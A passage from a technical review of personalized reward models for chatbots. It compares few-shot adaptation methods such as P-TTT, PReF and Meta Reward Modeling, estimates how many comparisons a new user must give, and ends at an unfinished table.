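The experiment's design makes this kind of shortcut easy for the model to learn. Each training comparison came with four past pairs drawn at random from a fixed pool of 100, which allows almost 4 million different sets of four. UF-P-2 has 7,516 training comparisons, so nearly every one has its own set. If a comparison keeps the same set throughout training, the model can memorize the right answer for each set of questions without learning anything from the user's choices. Test comparisons come with new sets, for which it has memorized no answers. This is my explanation of how the shortcut could work. Reversing the user's past choices for the training comparisons would test it, because a model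 that had memorized the questions would keep its predictions there too.

Because the draw was random, the past questions in these data sets also contain no information about the user. A model that relies on them will have low accuracy on the test, which makes the problem easy to detect. Real users choose their own topics, so a model could rely on those topics and still predict quite well, and only something like the reversal test would show that it was doing so.

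Wang and colleagues tried to remedy this in the Qwen model by telling it what the labels mean. In both training and testing, they instructed the model to compare the chosen and rejected responses, infer what the user likes, and reward new responses accordingly.

| Data set | Flip rate without instruction | Flip rate with instruction | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
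| UF-P-2 | 6.8% | 9.0% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| UF-P-4 | 20.8% | 8.2% | 60.5% | 58.8% |

The instruction helped slightly on one data set and made results worse on the other. But a model with half a billion parameters follows instructions poorly in general, so this is weak evidence about how an instruction would affect a large model.

### Writing choices into fast weights

Wang and colleagues propose Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), which uses the labels to change some of the model's weights for each user instead of relying on the model to infer what the labels mean.

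Each layer of a transformer contains an attention operation followed by a small network called an MLP. The MLP turns its input into a long vector k and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output, Wk. P-TTT uses W as the fast weights in every sixth layer and keeps the other weights the same for all users. At the last token (word or part of a word) of a response, k can summarize the whole prompt and response, because attention has access to all earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues call this vector the response's key.

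Adaptation and scoring go through these steps:

1. Start from the matrix W₀ that all users share.
2. For each past comparison, compute the key k⁺ of the chosen response and the key k⁻ of the rejected one. A mask on the attention operation keeps the two responses from influencing each other's keys.
3. Replace W with W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, where η is a step size, set to 0.5, and v is a vector explained below.
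4. Score a new response using the adapted matrix at its last token. The past comparisons are no longer part of the input.

P-TTT computes the vector v from v_r, the weights of the reward head, which is the final layer that turns the model's output into a single number. The reward rises when the output moves in the direction of v_r. A learned projection maps v_r to v, so that adding v to an MLP's output can raise the reward and subtracting v can lower it.

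Step 3 is an exact gradient step on the loss

v·(Wk⁻) − v·(Wk⁺),

which falls as the chosen response's output moves towards v and the rejected one's moves away from it. The loss is linear in W, so its gradient is the same whatever W is, and the model can apply the formula directly without running backpropagation for each user. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, unexpected choices pull harder, whereas here a choice that the model already expected moves W in the same way as a surprising one.

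To see how the adapted matrix affects a new response with key k, multiply the total change in W by k. The MLP's output changes by

η v Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺·k − kᵢ⁻·k).

Each product measures how similar the new response is to a past one. Similarity to a chosen response adds some of v to the output, and similarity to a rejected response subtracts some. The simplified attention layer in the earlier example computes the same sum, but P-TTT builds it into the update, so the model doesn't have to learn to compute it.

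In a network with a single adapted layer, the user's reward is the shared reward plus a weighted sum of the new key's coordinates, with weights proportional to Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻). The method therefore closely resembles ANIL, which adapts only a final layer of weights on learned features. This also lets a developer store one vector per adapted layer for each user instead of a whole matrix, and the order of the user's choices doesn't affect that vector.

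Training works as in MAML, except that the Hessian of the inner loss with respect to W is zero, so the correction factor I − αH is the identity for these weights. The model mainly has to learn to produce keys for which this fixed kind of update gives good predictions.

### When a reversal changes the prediction

Reversing a past choice swaps k⁺ and k⁻. Reversing all of them changes the sign of every term in the sum, and so of the total change in W. The reward margin for a new pair is the reward of one response minus the reward of the other. If this margin is M₀ before adaptation and the user's real choices change it to M₀ + Δ, the reversed choices change it to M₀ − Δ. Wang and colleagues prove this for a single transformer layer. In a deeper network, later layers may process the change asymmetrically, so the result may hold only roughly.

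The symmetry applies to the change in the margin, but the prediction depends on the margin itself. Suppose the keys in the invented example are just the scores for thoroughness and warmth, the starting weights are (1, 0), and each unit of similarity changes the reward by 1. The newcomer's three choices then add −1 × thoroughness + 2.5 × warmth to the reward.

| New response compared with its rival | Margin before adaptation | Margin with the real choices | Margin with reversed choices |
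|---|---|---|---|
| 1 less thorough, 0.3 warmer | −1 | 0.75 | −2.75 |
| 2 more thorough, 1.5 warmer | 2 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

The choices move the margin by 1.75 in both rows. In the upper row, reversing them changes the sign of the margin, so the prediction flips. In the lower row, the starting weights give the new response a margin of 2, so a change of 1.75 in the other direction doesn't flip the prediction. A correct prediction flips only if Δ is larger than the size of the starting margin. Strong shared preferences can therefore hide the effect of a user's choices even when the update uses them correctly.

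P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%, compared with 14.05% for in-context models. Some of this gap follows directly from the formula, since the update has the property the test measures. But the formula doesn't guarantee a high flip rate, because the proof covers reversing all the past choices, while the test often reverses only some of them. The change also has to be large enough to outweigh the starting margin on prompts that weren't in the training data.

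A high flip rate also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because it leaves out every pair the model originally got wrong. A model can respond strongly to the user's choices and still misjudge what they imply about a new response. With the Qwen model, P-TTT predicted 75.4% of test choices correctly on UF-P-2 and 64.0% on UF-P-4.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues removed P-TTT's two main components in turn, using the Qwen model. They first kept the matrix W as the fast weights but replaced the loss with one designed for predicting the next word. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%, and on all three data sets it was close to that of a shared reward model. Evidently, the update has to use the information about which response the user chose, not just store the history in weights.

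The other change was to update W at every token of the past responses and apply it at every token of the new one, instead of only at the last token. This lowered accuracy to 59.5% on UF-P-2 and from 64.0% to 50.2% on UF-P-4. Users judge whole responses, and most words in a chosen response have little to do with the choice.

Keeping the past comparisons in the input as well as in the fast weights barely changed accuracy on UF-P-2, from 75.4% to 75.8%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the fast weights retain the relevant information. We would also expect this result if the model can't get much out of comparisons in its input.

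Scoring a batch of 32 examples took between 2.4 and 4.7 seconds. P-TTT was faster than the in-context method and 6.2 to 9.7 times as fast as fine-tuning the model with three gradient steps per example. The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues reset and retrained the model for every example, even when several came from the same user. A developer would more likely fine-tune once per user and reuse the result, which requires storing a separate set of weights for each person.

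### Larger models and real people

The low flip rates come from models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, simulated users and four past comparisons. All the past comparisons came from the same pool of 100 pairs, so each pair appeared about 300 times on average during one pass through the UF-P-2 training data. This repetition makes the in-context models' failure more striking, because they had many chances to learn what a choice on each pair implied. It also makes P-TTT's task easier than it would be with real new users, whose comparisons the model has never seen.

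Nobody seems to have published the same reversal test for in-context reward models of a more realistic size. The closest is a workshop paper by Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*. They built a synthetic test in which either response can be better, depending on the user's preferences, so a model can't do well by recognizing general quality. Off-the-shelf language models struggled to infer preferences from feedback in their prompts. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and Jin and colleagues call fine-tuning "almost necessary".

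This supports the case for meta-training, but it doesn't show what the fine-tuned models learned from. Wang and colleagues' models were also trained on the task, and they came to perform better on the training data without learning to follow the user's choices. Checking the larger models for the same problem would require reversing the labels while keeping the rest of the history fixed.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from much larger models and real people. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a permitted answer. Four large language models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then predicted each annotator's judgments from one to eight of that person's earlier ones. For harmlessness, average accuracy was 45.2% without any examples and 48.9% with them. For helpfulness,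 it rose only from 49.6% to 50.1%. Adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their judgments raised accuracy to 50.5% for harmlessness and 53.7% for helpfulness.

He et al. report that examples from a different annotator helped far less than examples from the same annotator. The researchers had chosen the conversations, so the topics should reveal little about the annotator, which makes it more likely that the models used the judgments or the explanations. But swapping annotators changes both at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The benefit was also small, and the predictions were no better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer.

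Experiments on classification suggest that model size may matter. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on prompts whose examples had the wrong labels, such as "negative" for a favourable review. Larger models were better at following the flipped labels, while smaller ones tended to stick to the usual meanings. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy was 92.5% after eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. A model that fully adopted the flipped labels would have scored close to zero.

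A model's ability to follow flipped labels depends on its training as well as its size. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), teaching models to follow instructions weakened this ability. Training them on examples with arbitrary labels restored it, even though none of those labels were flipped. Arbitrary labels have no usual meaning, so the model has to learn from the examples what they stand for.

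Reversed preferences may be easier for a model to follow than reversed sentiment labels. Calling a glowing review negative contradicts the meaning of "negative", whereas a reversed history often describes a person with different tastes. A large in-context reward model might therefore have a much higher flip rate than the small ones did. But a history of long chatbot responses is harder to interpret than eight short reviews.

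Wang and colleagues' exact procedure can't be repeated with real people, because nobody knows what someone with the opposite choices would have preferred in each new pair. A simpler version needs only existing data. Researchers could give the model a PRISM participant's real support set, then the same set with the labels reversed, and measure how well it predicts that participant's actual choices in the query set each time. The topics, prompts and responses would be identical, so any systematic drop in accuracy would have to come from the reversed labels.

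## How many comparisons a new user must give

Each comparison gives a reward model at most one bit of information about the user, enough to halve a set of equally likely user types. Even the best model therefore needs at least four comparisons to identify one of 16 such types. Four are enough only if each comparison splits the remaining types in half and the user always chooses as their type would.

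### Noisy choices

People misread answers, hurry, or hardly care which of two responses they get. Suppose that a user's choice matches their underlying preference with probability p, and that the mismatches are random. One comparison then carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. Dividing the four bits needed for 16 types by this figure gives the smallest average number of comparisons that could identify the type with near certainty.

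| Choices that match the preference | Most information per comparison | Comparisons needed for 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 4 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 7.5 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 14.4 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 34 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 138 |

Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how noisy real choices are. If the researchers all had the same underlying preferences and disagreed only through random error, each of them matched those preferences about 84% of the time. If their tastes also differed, the 84% figure would be higher. So 80% is a reasonable guess, though choices between two good chatbot answers may well be noisier.

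A model needs fewer comparisons if it doesn't have to identify a user's type with certainty. At 80% reliability, getting the type right nine times out of ten still takes at least 12 comparisons. The model also needs fewer if some types are much more common than others. In the invented population where 80% of users are type A and 20% are type B, there are only 0.72 bits to learn.

In practice, a new user usually must give more comparisons, because few questions split the user types evenly. If nine types in ten prefer the same response and choices are 80% reliable, a comparison provides about 0.10 bits of information, a little over a third of what an even split would provide.

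### Weights that can take any value

Few people fit exactly into one of 16 types. If a user's reward is a sum of K base reward functions with continuous weights, no finite number of comparisons determines the weights exactly, so the goal is a close estimate.

The Hessian of the Bradley–Terry loss gives the answer. A more sharply curved loss leaves less room for the weights to move without fitting the choices noticeably worse. Let d be the vector of differences between the two responses, one for each base function, and p the probability of the user's choice. The comparison then adds

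p (1 − p) d dᵀ

to the Hessian. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at ¼, when the choice could go either way. If the two responses typically differ by about one unit on each base function, and the differences are unrelated, n comparisons produce a curvature of at most n/4 in every direction. Without help from other users' data, the typical error in the K weights together is then at least about

2 √(K/n).

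With two base functions, the error in the weights is 1.6 after three comparisons, 0.9 after ten and 0.45 after 40. The users in the invented example have weights of around 1, so ten comparisons leave an error almost as large as the weights themselves. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With six base functions, getting the error down to 0.45 takes 120 comparisons.

Identifying a user's type is much easier than estimating continuous weights. Each additional informative comparison reduces the chance of choosing the wrong type by a roughly constant factor, whereas the error in continuous weights shrinks more and more slowly.

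A reward model can still make useful predictions for a new user from a few comparisons, for two reasons. First, the learned starting point or encoder supplies a prior over users' preferences, so the comparisons only need to refine it. Second, the model only needs the right sign of the reward difference to rank two responses correctly, and fairly inaccurate weights often give that.

### What the newcomer's data can't fix

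*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF. Like Bose and colleagues' LoRe, PReF learns base reward functions from many users, then freezes them and fits only the new user's weights. It fits those weights by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

For the second stage they borrow a theorem about logistic bandits, which are problems where a learner chooses questions and gets yes-or-no answers. Let λ be the newcomer's true weights and λₜ the estimate after about t comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every t at once,

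‖λ − λₜ‖ ≤ C K log(t/δ),

where C is a constant. The distance on the left is measured by the Hessian, so an error counts for more in directions that the comparisons have tested thoroughly. As comparisons accumulate in every direction the Hessian grows roughly in proportion to t, and the error in the weights themselves falls at roughly the rate 1/√t, apart from the logarithm.

The theorem assumes that the base functions are known, that the new user's reward is exactly a weighted sum of them, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the difference vectors have length at most 1. Because the base functions are assumed known, the bound does not depend on the number of comparisons from earlier users.

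The error in a predicted reward difference has two parts. One comes from using the wrong weights on the learned base functions, and the other is the error that would remain even with the best possible weights. More comparisons from the new user reduce only the first part. If no base function measures humour, a new user who cares mostly about jokes could answer a thousand questions and still get poor predictions. Fixing that requires better base functions, and so more or better data from other people.

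The theorem is a poor guide to whether, say, 15 comparisons are enough. The version of the bound that Shenfeld and colleagues can compute has an additional factor of e^K, about 400 for six base functions. They report that the method does much better in practice than this bound suggests.

To test how much earlier users' data matter, Singh and colleagues gave FSPO eight choices from each simulated newcomer and varied the share of the training data it learned from. Its win rate was 82.6% with all the data, 78.3% with half and 70.1% with a tenth. The fully trained model achieves about the same win rate as the last with only two to four choices. Part of the drop may be because a model trained on less data writes worse responses in general.

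Shenfeld and colleagues also found that predictions for new users improved with more training data and larger networks, and that network size mattered less when there was plenty of data. With 40 comparisons from each new user, predictions improved as the number of base functions increased to about six, but improved little after that. Cai and colleagues, who also used PRISM, saw no noticeable improvement beyond two functions.

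The labels may explain the difference. PReF's first stage works best when many people judge the same pairs, which PRISM participants rarely did. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models simulate the participants and label the answers, which gave 50 users' preferences for each prompt. These labels are probably more consistent than people's own choices, and 40 comparisons are far more than most PRISM participants supplied. More consistent labels and more comparisons would both make additional base functions easier to use.

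### Accuracy by number of comparisons

The studies use very different numbers of comparisons, and their accuracies and win rates are not on the same scale.

| Method | Comparisons per newcomer | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM, Cai and colleagues | All those in about three dialogues | Real | 64.9% accuracy |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Reddit TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | 50 | Real | 69.0% accuracy |
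| VPL on UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues | 2 to 8 | Simulated | 61.5% accuracy |
| SPL on UF-P-4, Kim and Kim | 2 to 4; up to 8 | Simulated | 58.1%; 61.6% accuracy |
| P-TTT on UF-P-4, Wang and colleagues | 4 | Simulated | 64.0% accuracy |
| FSPO on Roleplay, Singh and colleagues | 1; 2; 4; 8 | Simulated | 65.7%; 69.3%; 72.1%; 82.6% win rate |
| FSPO, Singh and colleagues | 9 | 50 real people | 68.2% win rate |
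| PReF on Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues | 5; 10; 20 | Simulated | 77%; 83%; 85% |
| VPL on Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues | 5; 10; 20 | Simulated | 78%; 80%; 80% |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 15 | 28 real people | 67% win rate |

Shenfeld and colleagues describe the Attributes results as AUC in the text but as win rates in the table's caption. AUC measures how well the reward model separates preferred from rejected responses, and guessing scores 50%. The pattern across 5, 10 and 20 choices is the same under either label.

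In Attributes, each simulated user has two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as wanting long answers or short ones, which makes 84 possible users. Identifying one of them takes 6.4 bits, and each comparison gives at most one bit, so a new user must give at least seven comparisons even without noise. PReF's score rises by six points between five and ten comparisons, but by only two more between ten and 20. This is roughly what we would expect if ten comparisons reveal most of what there is to learn about a user.

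VPL matches PReF at five choices but stops improving after ten. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that methods like VPL have trouble using many examples. They may be right, but VPL's original training on language data used at most eight choices at a time. The comparison doesn't rule out that the encoder handles 20 choices badly only because it has rarely or never processed that many.

FSPO's win rate rises by 10.5 points between four choices and eight, more than it does between one and four, so it shows no sign of leveling off. Its Roleplay users come from long descriptions with many independent traits, so eight choices are unlikely to reveal everything about them. Strangely, with one or two choices FSPO does worse than the IPO model, which has no information about the user. FSPO's training may not have suited such small support sets.

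Cai and colleagues varied the number of examples for real unseen users on both PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. Every method became steadily more accurate with more examples, and Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate throughout. GPO and VPL also did well with few examples. LoRe, which does no meta-training, improved noticeably only when it had more examples. This fits the argument that meta-training helps most when there is little data to fit.

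Comparisons also vary in how much evidence they provide. A PRISM participant who rates four answers to one prompt implicitly makes six comparisons. Without ties, four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so those six comparisons together carry at most 4.6 bits. Six comparisons on separate prompts could carry up to six bits and would cover more subjects.

Asking people what they want may also reduce the number of comparisons needed. PRISM participants wrote instructions for how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Shenfeld and colleagues gave these instructions to a language model, and its responses beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. However, a language model made the comparisons and judged the responses, so the result may partly reflect how consistently one model imitates a person.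 People judging for themselves might give higher ratings to responses based on their own instructions.

### Fifteen choices from real volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights and the last 15 to test them, but the volunteers didn't know this. In the test, one answer was GPT-4o's default response and the other was a version of it personalized with the fitted weights. Volunteers chose the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

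If the 420 test choices were all independent, the interval would run from about 62% to 72%. The reported interval is twice as wide, presumably because Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it from the volunteers' individual win rates. If so, those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 12 with 15 choices each. Some volunteers must then have liked the personalized answers much more than others did, and 15 comparisons may have been enough for some people but not for others.

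The base functions came entirely from the simulated Attributes users, so the population data required no human labelling. That makes the result more impressive if it reflects personalization. But in this study, as in FSPO's, no volunteer saw answers adapted to somebody else's choices, so a change that most people like, such as making GPT-4o's answers shorter, could also have won a majority.

The study also used a single support size of 15 choices. It is evidence that a system which collects that many can please people more often than the default, but it does not show whether five would have worked as well.

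### Asking better questions

A model that chooses its own questions can avoid the ones with predictable answers. One way to choose is by information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. In the invented population of 80% type A and 20% type B, the pairs in the three choices have the following expected gains before the newcomer has answered anything.

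| Pair | Difference in thoroughness | Difference in warmth | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.09 bits |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Pair 1 with both differences doubled | −2 | 1 | 0.39 bits |

Pair 3 again gives no information. Doubling the differences in pair 1 more than doubles the information, because under the Bradley–Terry model people choose less randomly when the responses are further apart. A good comparison therefore uses responses that differ clearly on something people disagree about.

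Poddar and colleagues use this idea in VPL. They draw many candidate sets of questions from the preference data, calculate how much the answers to each set should reveal about the latent code, and ask the user the set that should reveal the most. The calculation is simple because the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution. In simulated control tasks, policies reached the same performance with half as many questions as with randomly chosen ones.

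They suggest using the same approach with language models but didn't test it there. The approach depends on the encoder's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be unreliable without the KL penalty, as on UF-P. If the code has collapsed, no answer changes it, so every question has an expected gain of zero.

PReF, from Shenfeld and colleagues, chooses questions one at a time, so each can depend on the previous answers. It asks about the pair of responses whose predicted reward difference could be furthest off, given the weights that remain plausible. With K base functions, this means choosing a pair that differs in the direction in which the Hessian is smallest. That direction is the mixture of qualities that past comparisons have tested least.

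In the invented example, three sets of weights, (0, 1), (0.4, 1) and (−1, 1), all fitted the newcomer's three choices. At the weights reached after one gradient step, the least-tested direction is about (0.8, 0.6), so the next question should offer one response that is both more thorough and warmer than the other. The three sets of weights do not all predict the same choice for such a pair, so the answer helps settle whether this person dislikes thoroughness.

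A suitable pair of responses may not exist in any data set, so PReF generates one. It steers a language model towards one response that scores half a unit in the wanted direction and another that scores half a unit in the opposite direction. With simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

With human users, selecting pairs may not reduce the number of comparisons as much as it could, because the pairs that are most informative in theory can look identical to people, as Hejna and Sadigh's robot clips often did. Both selection methods also rely on what the model has already learned. If no base function measures humour, PReF will never select a pair to learn about the user's taste in jokes, however uncertain that taste is. A system can also choose questions only if the user agrees to answer them. If a user just clicks on the better of two answers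 now and then, the comparisons depend on what that user happened to ask.

### Choosing among ready-made reward models

The number of comparisons also depends on how many possibilities the model considers. Hypothesis reweighting considers only combinations of a fixed set of reward models. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attach 100 small output layers, or heads, to one language model and train them on the same pooled comparisons. Each head is a complete reward model. To keep the heads from becoming identical, they add the output of a different fixed random network to each one. The heads then tend to agree where the training data are clear and differ where several interpretations fit.

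This is a test of how well a few choices can guide adaptation when it only has to pick from existing candidates. It is not meta-learning across users, because training uses no information about who made which choice.

For a newcomer, count the number of choices mₖ that head k gets wrong. Its weight is

wₖ = e^(−mₖ) / Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ),

and the newcomer's reward is the weighted average of the heads' rewards. Every additional mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others.

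For example, three heads might have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) for thoroughness and warmth. The first gets two of a new user's three choices wrong and the others get none wrong, so their shares change from a third each to 6%, 47% and 47%. This raises the predicted probability of the user's fourth choice from 55% to 67%. The update uses no gradient step, and the two heads that fit equally well keep equal influence.

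The formula, which counts each head's mistakes, is what Bayes' rule gives if each head describes a person who picks the response it ranks higher 73% of the time. Each choice then provides at most 0.16 bits of information, so singling out one of 100 equally likely heads would take at least 42 choices. After five or ten choices, the method can only shift influence towards a group of heads that fit reasonably well.

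This caution seems to help. Lee and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, which penalizes a head more for a confident mistake and has no upper limit, so a single odd choice can practically eliminate a head that is otherwise right. On a set of prompts that a chatbot should refuse to answer, accuracy with ten examples was 71.3% when they counted mistakes, 62.3% with cross-entropy, and 58.6% with equal weights.

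The main test was RewardBench, a benchmark with parts covering chat, safety and reasoning. The method used a few labelled examples from each part to judge the rest of that part.

| Reward model | Original model | Equal weights | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

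Lee and colleagues say this beats the best models of each size with one to five examples. For the smaller model, one example made the predictions worse, and five made them as good as the original model's. When they used the heads to select summaries, one example did slightly worse than equal weights (a win rate of 60.0% against 61.4%), while 16 examples raised the win rate to 63.5%. In a comparison of methods for combining reward models, accuracy also rose slowly, from 83.9% with one example to 85.7% with five and 87.7% with 40.

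Most of these targets are data sets rather than individual people. Five examples from a set of harmful requests make it obvious that the task is to refuse, but five choices by one person about holidays and recipes are much harder to interpret. The RewardBench results therefore probably understate how many comparisons a new user must give.

The heads also limit how accurate reweighting can be, however many comparisons a user gives. Reweighting searches a small set of possible reward models, which is quick, but the set may not include one that fits the user. On a data set about harmless answers, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, but a model fine-tuned on that data reached 73.3%. In a synthetic test, fine-tuning did worse than reweighting with few examples and overtook it as examples accumulated.

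### Why there is no single number

With five comparisons per user, PReF beat a shared reward model on simulated users with two traits each. FSPO was still improving rapidly at eight comparisons. In Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments, where every parameter of the reward model could change, a new task required hundreds or even thousands of comparisons.

Much of this spread comes from how many independent ways users can still differ after the model has learned from other people. Each additional weight requires more comparisons, and so does each doubling of the number of user types. Noise in users' choices multiplies the total. Lowering the reliability of those choices from 90% to 70% raises the minimum number of comparisons more than fourfold, which is a larger effect than the saving from well-chosen questions in either study that measured it.

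The number of comparisons also depends on the user and on how the predictions will be used. If a user's preferences are close to the learned starting point, the reward model predicts them well before the user gives any comparisons, while a user with unusual preferences may have to give many. Picking the better of two very different answers requires only a rough idea of the user's preferences. Training a chatbot on the reward requires a more accurate model, because training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the model overrates, including ones unlike anything the user has judged.

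Shenfeld and colleagues propose asking a new chatbot user 10 to 20 questions. That range is a sensible starting point for an experiment, but the evidence for it comes mainly from simulated people. Researchers could test it by collecting 40 choices from each of several hundred people and adapting responses to each person's first 5, 10, 20 and 40 choices. The same people would then judge these responses alongside responses adapted to a stranger's choices.

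## Accuracy compared with one reward model for everyone

Asking a new user 10 to 20 questions is worthwhile only if the adapted model then predicts that person's choices better than a shared reward model, which needs no answers from the user. In a fair comparison, both models use the same training data and the same underlying language model. Otherwise, a gain from better data or a better language model can look like a benefit of adaptation.

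### Real users

Cai and colleagues compared most of the methods described so far on real people's choices. They also tested PAL, which treats each user as a blend of a few typical users, and SynthesizeMe, in which a language model writes a description of the user. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) introduced SynthesizeMe in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*.

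The table shows accuracy for unseen users. In the two Reddit TL;DR settings, each training user contributes 100 or 150 comparisons, and each unseen user contributes 50.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR (100) | Reddit TL;DR (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
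| Variational Preference Learning (VPL) | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, V1 embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, V2 embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The variant in the last row uses embeddings from the newer Skywork-Reward V2, while most of the other methods, including the shared model, use V1, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. With no further training, V2 is already 0.6 points more accurate than V1 on PRISM and 1.9 points more accurate on Reddit TL;DR.

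When both use V1 embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beats the shared model by 0.7 percentage points on PRISM (seven more correct predictions per 1,000) and by 1.2 and 1.3 points on Reddit TL;DR. It beats SynthesizeMe, the best competing method on PRISM, by 0.4 points, but Cai and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on only a quarter of each user's comparisons because it was slow. They mark only the V2 variant's gains as statistically significant.

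Most of the improvement over the original Skywork model comes from training a shared model on other PRISM participants' choices, which adds 4.7 points. Adapting to individual users with the best method adds another 0.7 points.

Another shared model reached almost the same accuracy. *PEBS* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pooled PRISM comparisons, and it correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 held-out participants, about three points more than a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The two studies prepared the data differently, so their similar accuracy may be partly luck, but making the shared model larger helped considerably more than adaptation did in the other study.

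Training a separate model for each person works poorly with only a few comparisons per person. *EXACT* (2026) reports a baseline that trains separate adapter weights on each user's comparisons. For ten PRISM users with about 20 comparisons each, the baseline's accuracy was between 49.6% and 58.9%, depending on the base model.

### The same embeddings for every method

A newer study, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tests the shared model, GPO, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling on the same Skywork V2 embeddings. It covers Reddit TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. It also covers two data sets with simulated users, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, each simulated user weights several ratings that people gave the responses. The figures are again for unseen users.

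| Method | Reddit TL;DR (100) | Chatbot Arena | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V2, no further training | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 67.4% |
| Shared reward model | 64.3% | 78.1% | 89.0% | 63.2% |
| GPO | 64.6% | 77.7% | 89.6% | 66.4% |
| LoRe | 68.4% | 78.4% | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.8% | 77.2% | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| PerSPL | 70.1% | 81.0% | 95.5% | 71.2% |

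On Reddit TL;DR, Meta Reward Modeling beat a shared model by 5.5 points in Xu and colleagues' study, compared with 1.2 points in Cai and colleagues' earlier one. The 5.5 points probably overstate the benefit of adaptation, because Xu and colleagues' shared model seems to have trained badly. It scored 64.3%, slightly worse than Skywork with no further training, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across five runs, compared with 0.6 for Meta Reward Modeling. The earlier study's shared model scored 67.8% with older embeddings, while Meta Reward Modeling with V2 embeddings scored nearly the same in both studies (69.8% and 69.6%). The HelpSteer2 comparison has the same problem, since training the shared model made it 4.2 points worse.

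Chatbot Arena is the better test of ordinary chatbot use, because visitors ask their own questions. After 12 comparisons from each unseen user, Meta Reward Modeling was 0.9 points less accurate than the shared model, and LoRe was 0.3 points more accurate. Both differences are smaller than the standard error. Each run had only 571 test comparisons, so even if they all came from unseen users, an accuracy near 78% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points.

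PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' own method, did better by also learning from a large pool of unlabelled responses. It uses the reward model's scores to guess which of these responses a particular user would like, then trains on the confident guesses. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure. For example, a model can score the chosen and rejected responses 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. It gets both comparisons right, but scores the rejected response to the first prompt far above the chosen response to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.

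PerSPL has the same kind of reward function as LoRe, so its 2.6-point lead over LoRe on Chatbot Arena presumably comes from the extra responses and the way it uses them. Its 2.9-point lead over the shared model doesn't measure the benefit of personalization, because a shared model might also improve with the extra responses. Xu and colleagues didn't include existing shared methods that learn from unlabelled responses in the comparison.

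### Simulated users

The gains look very different in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where every user is simulated. These are their results with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
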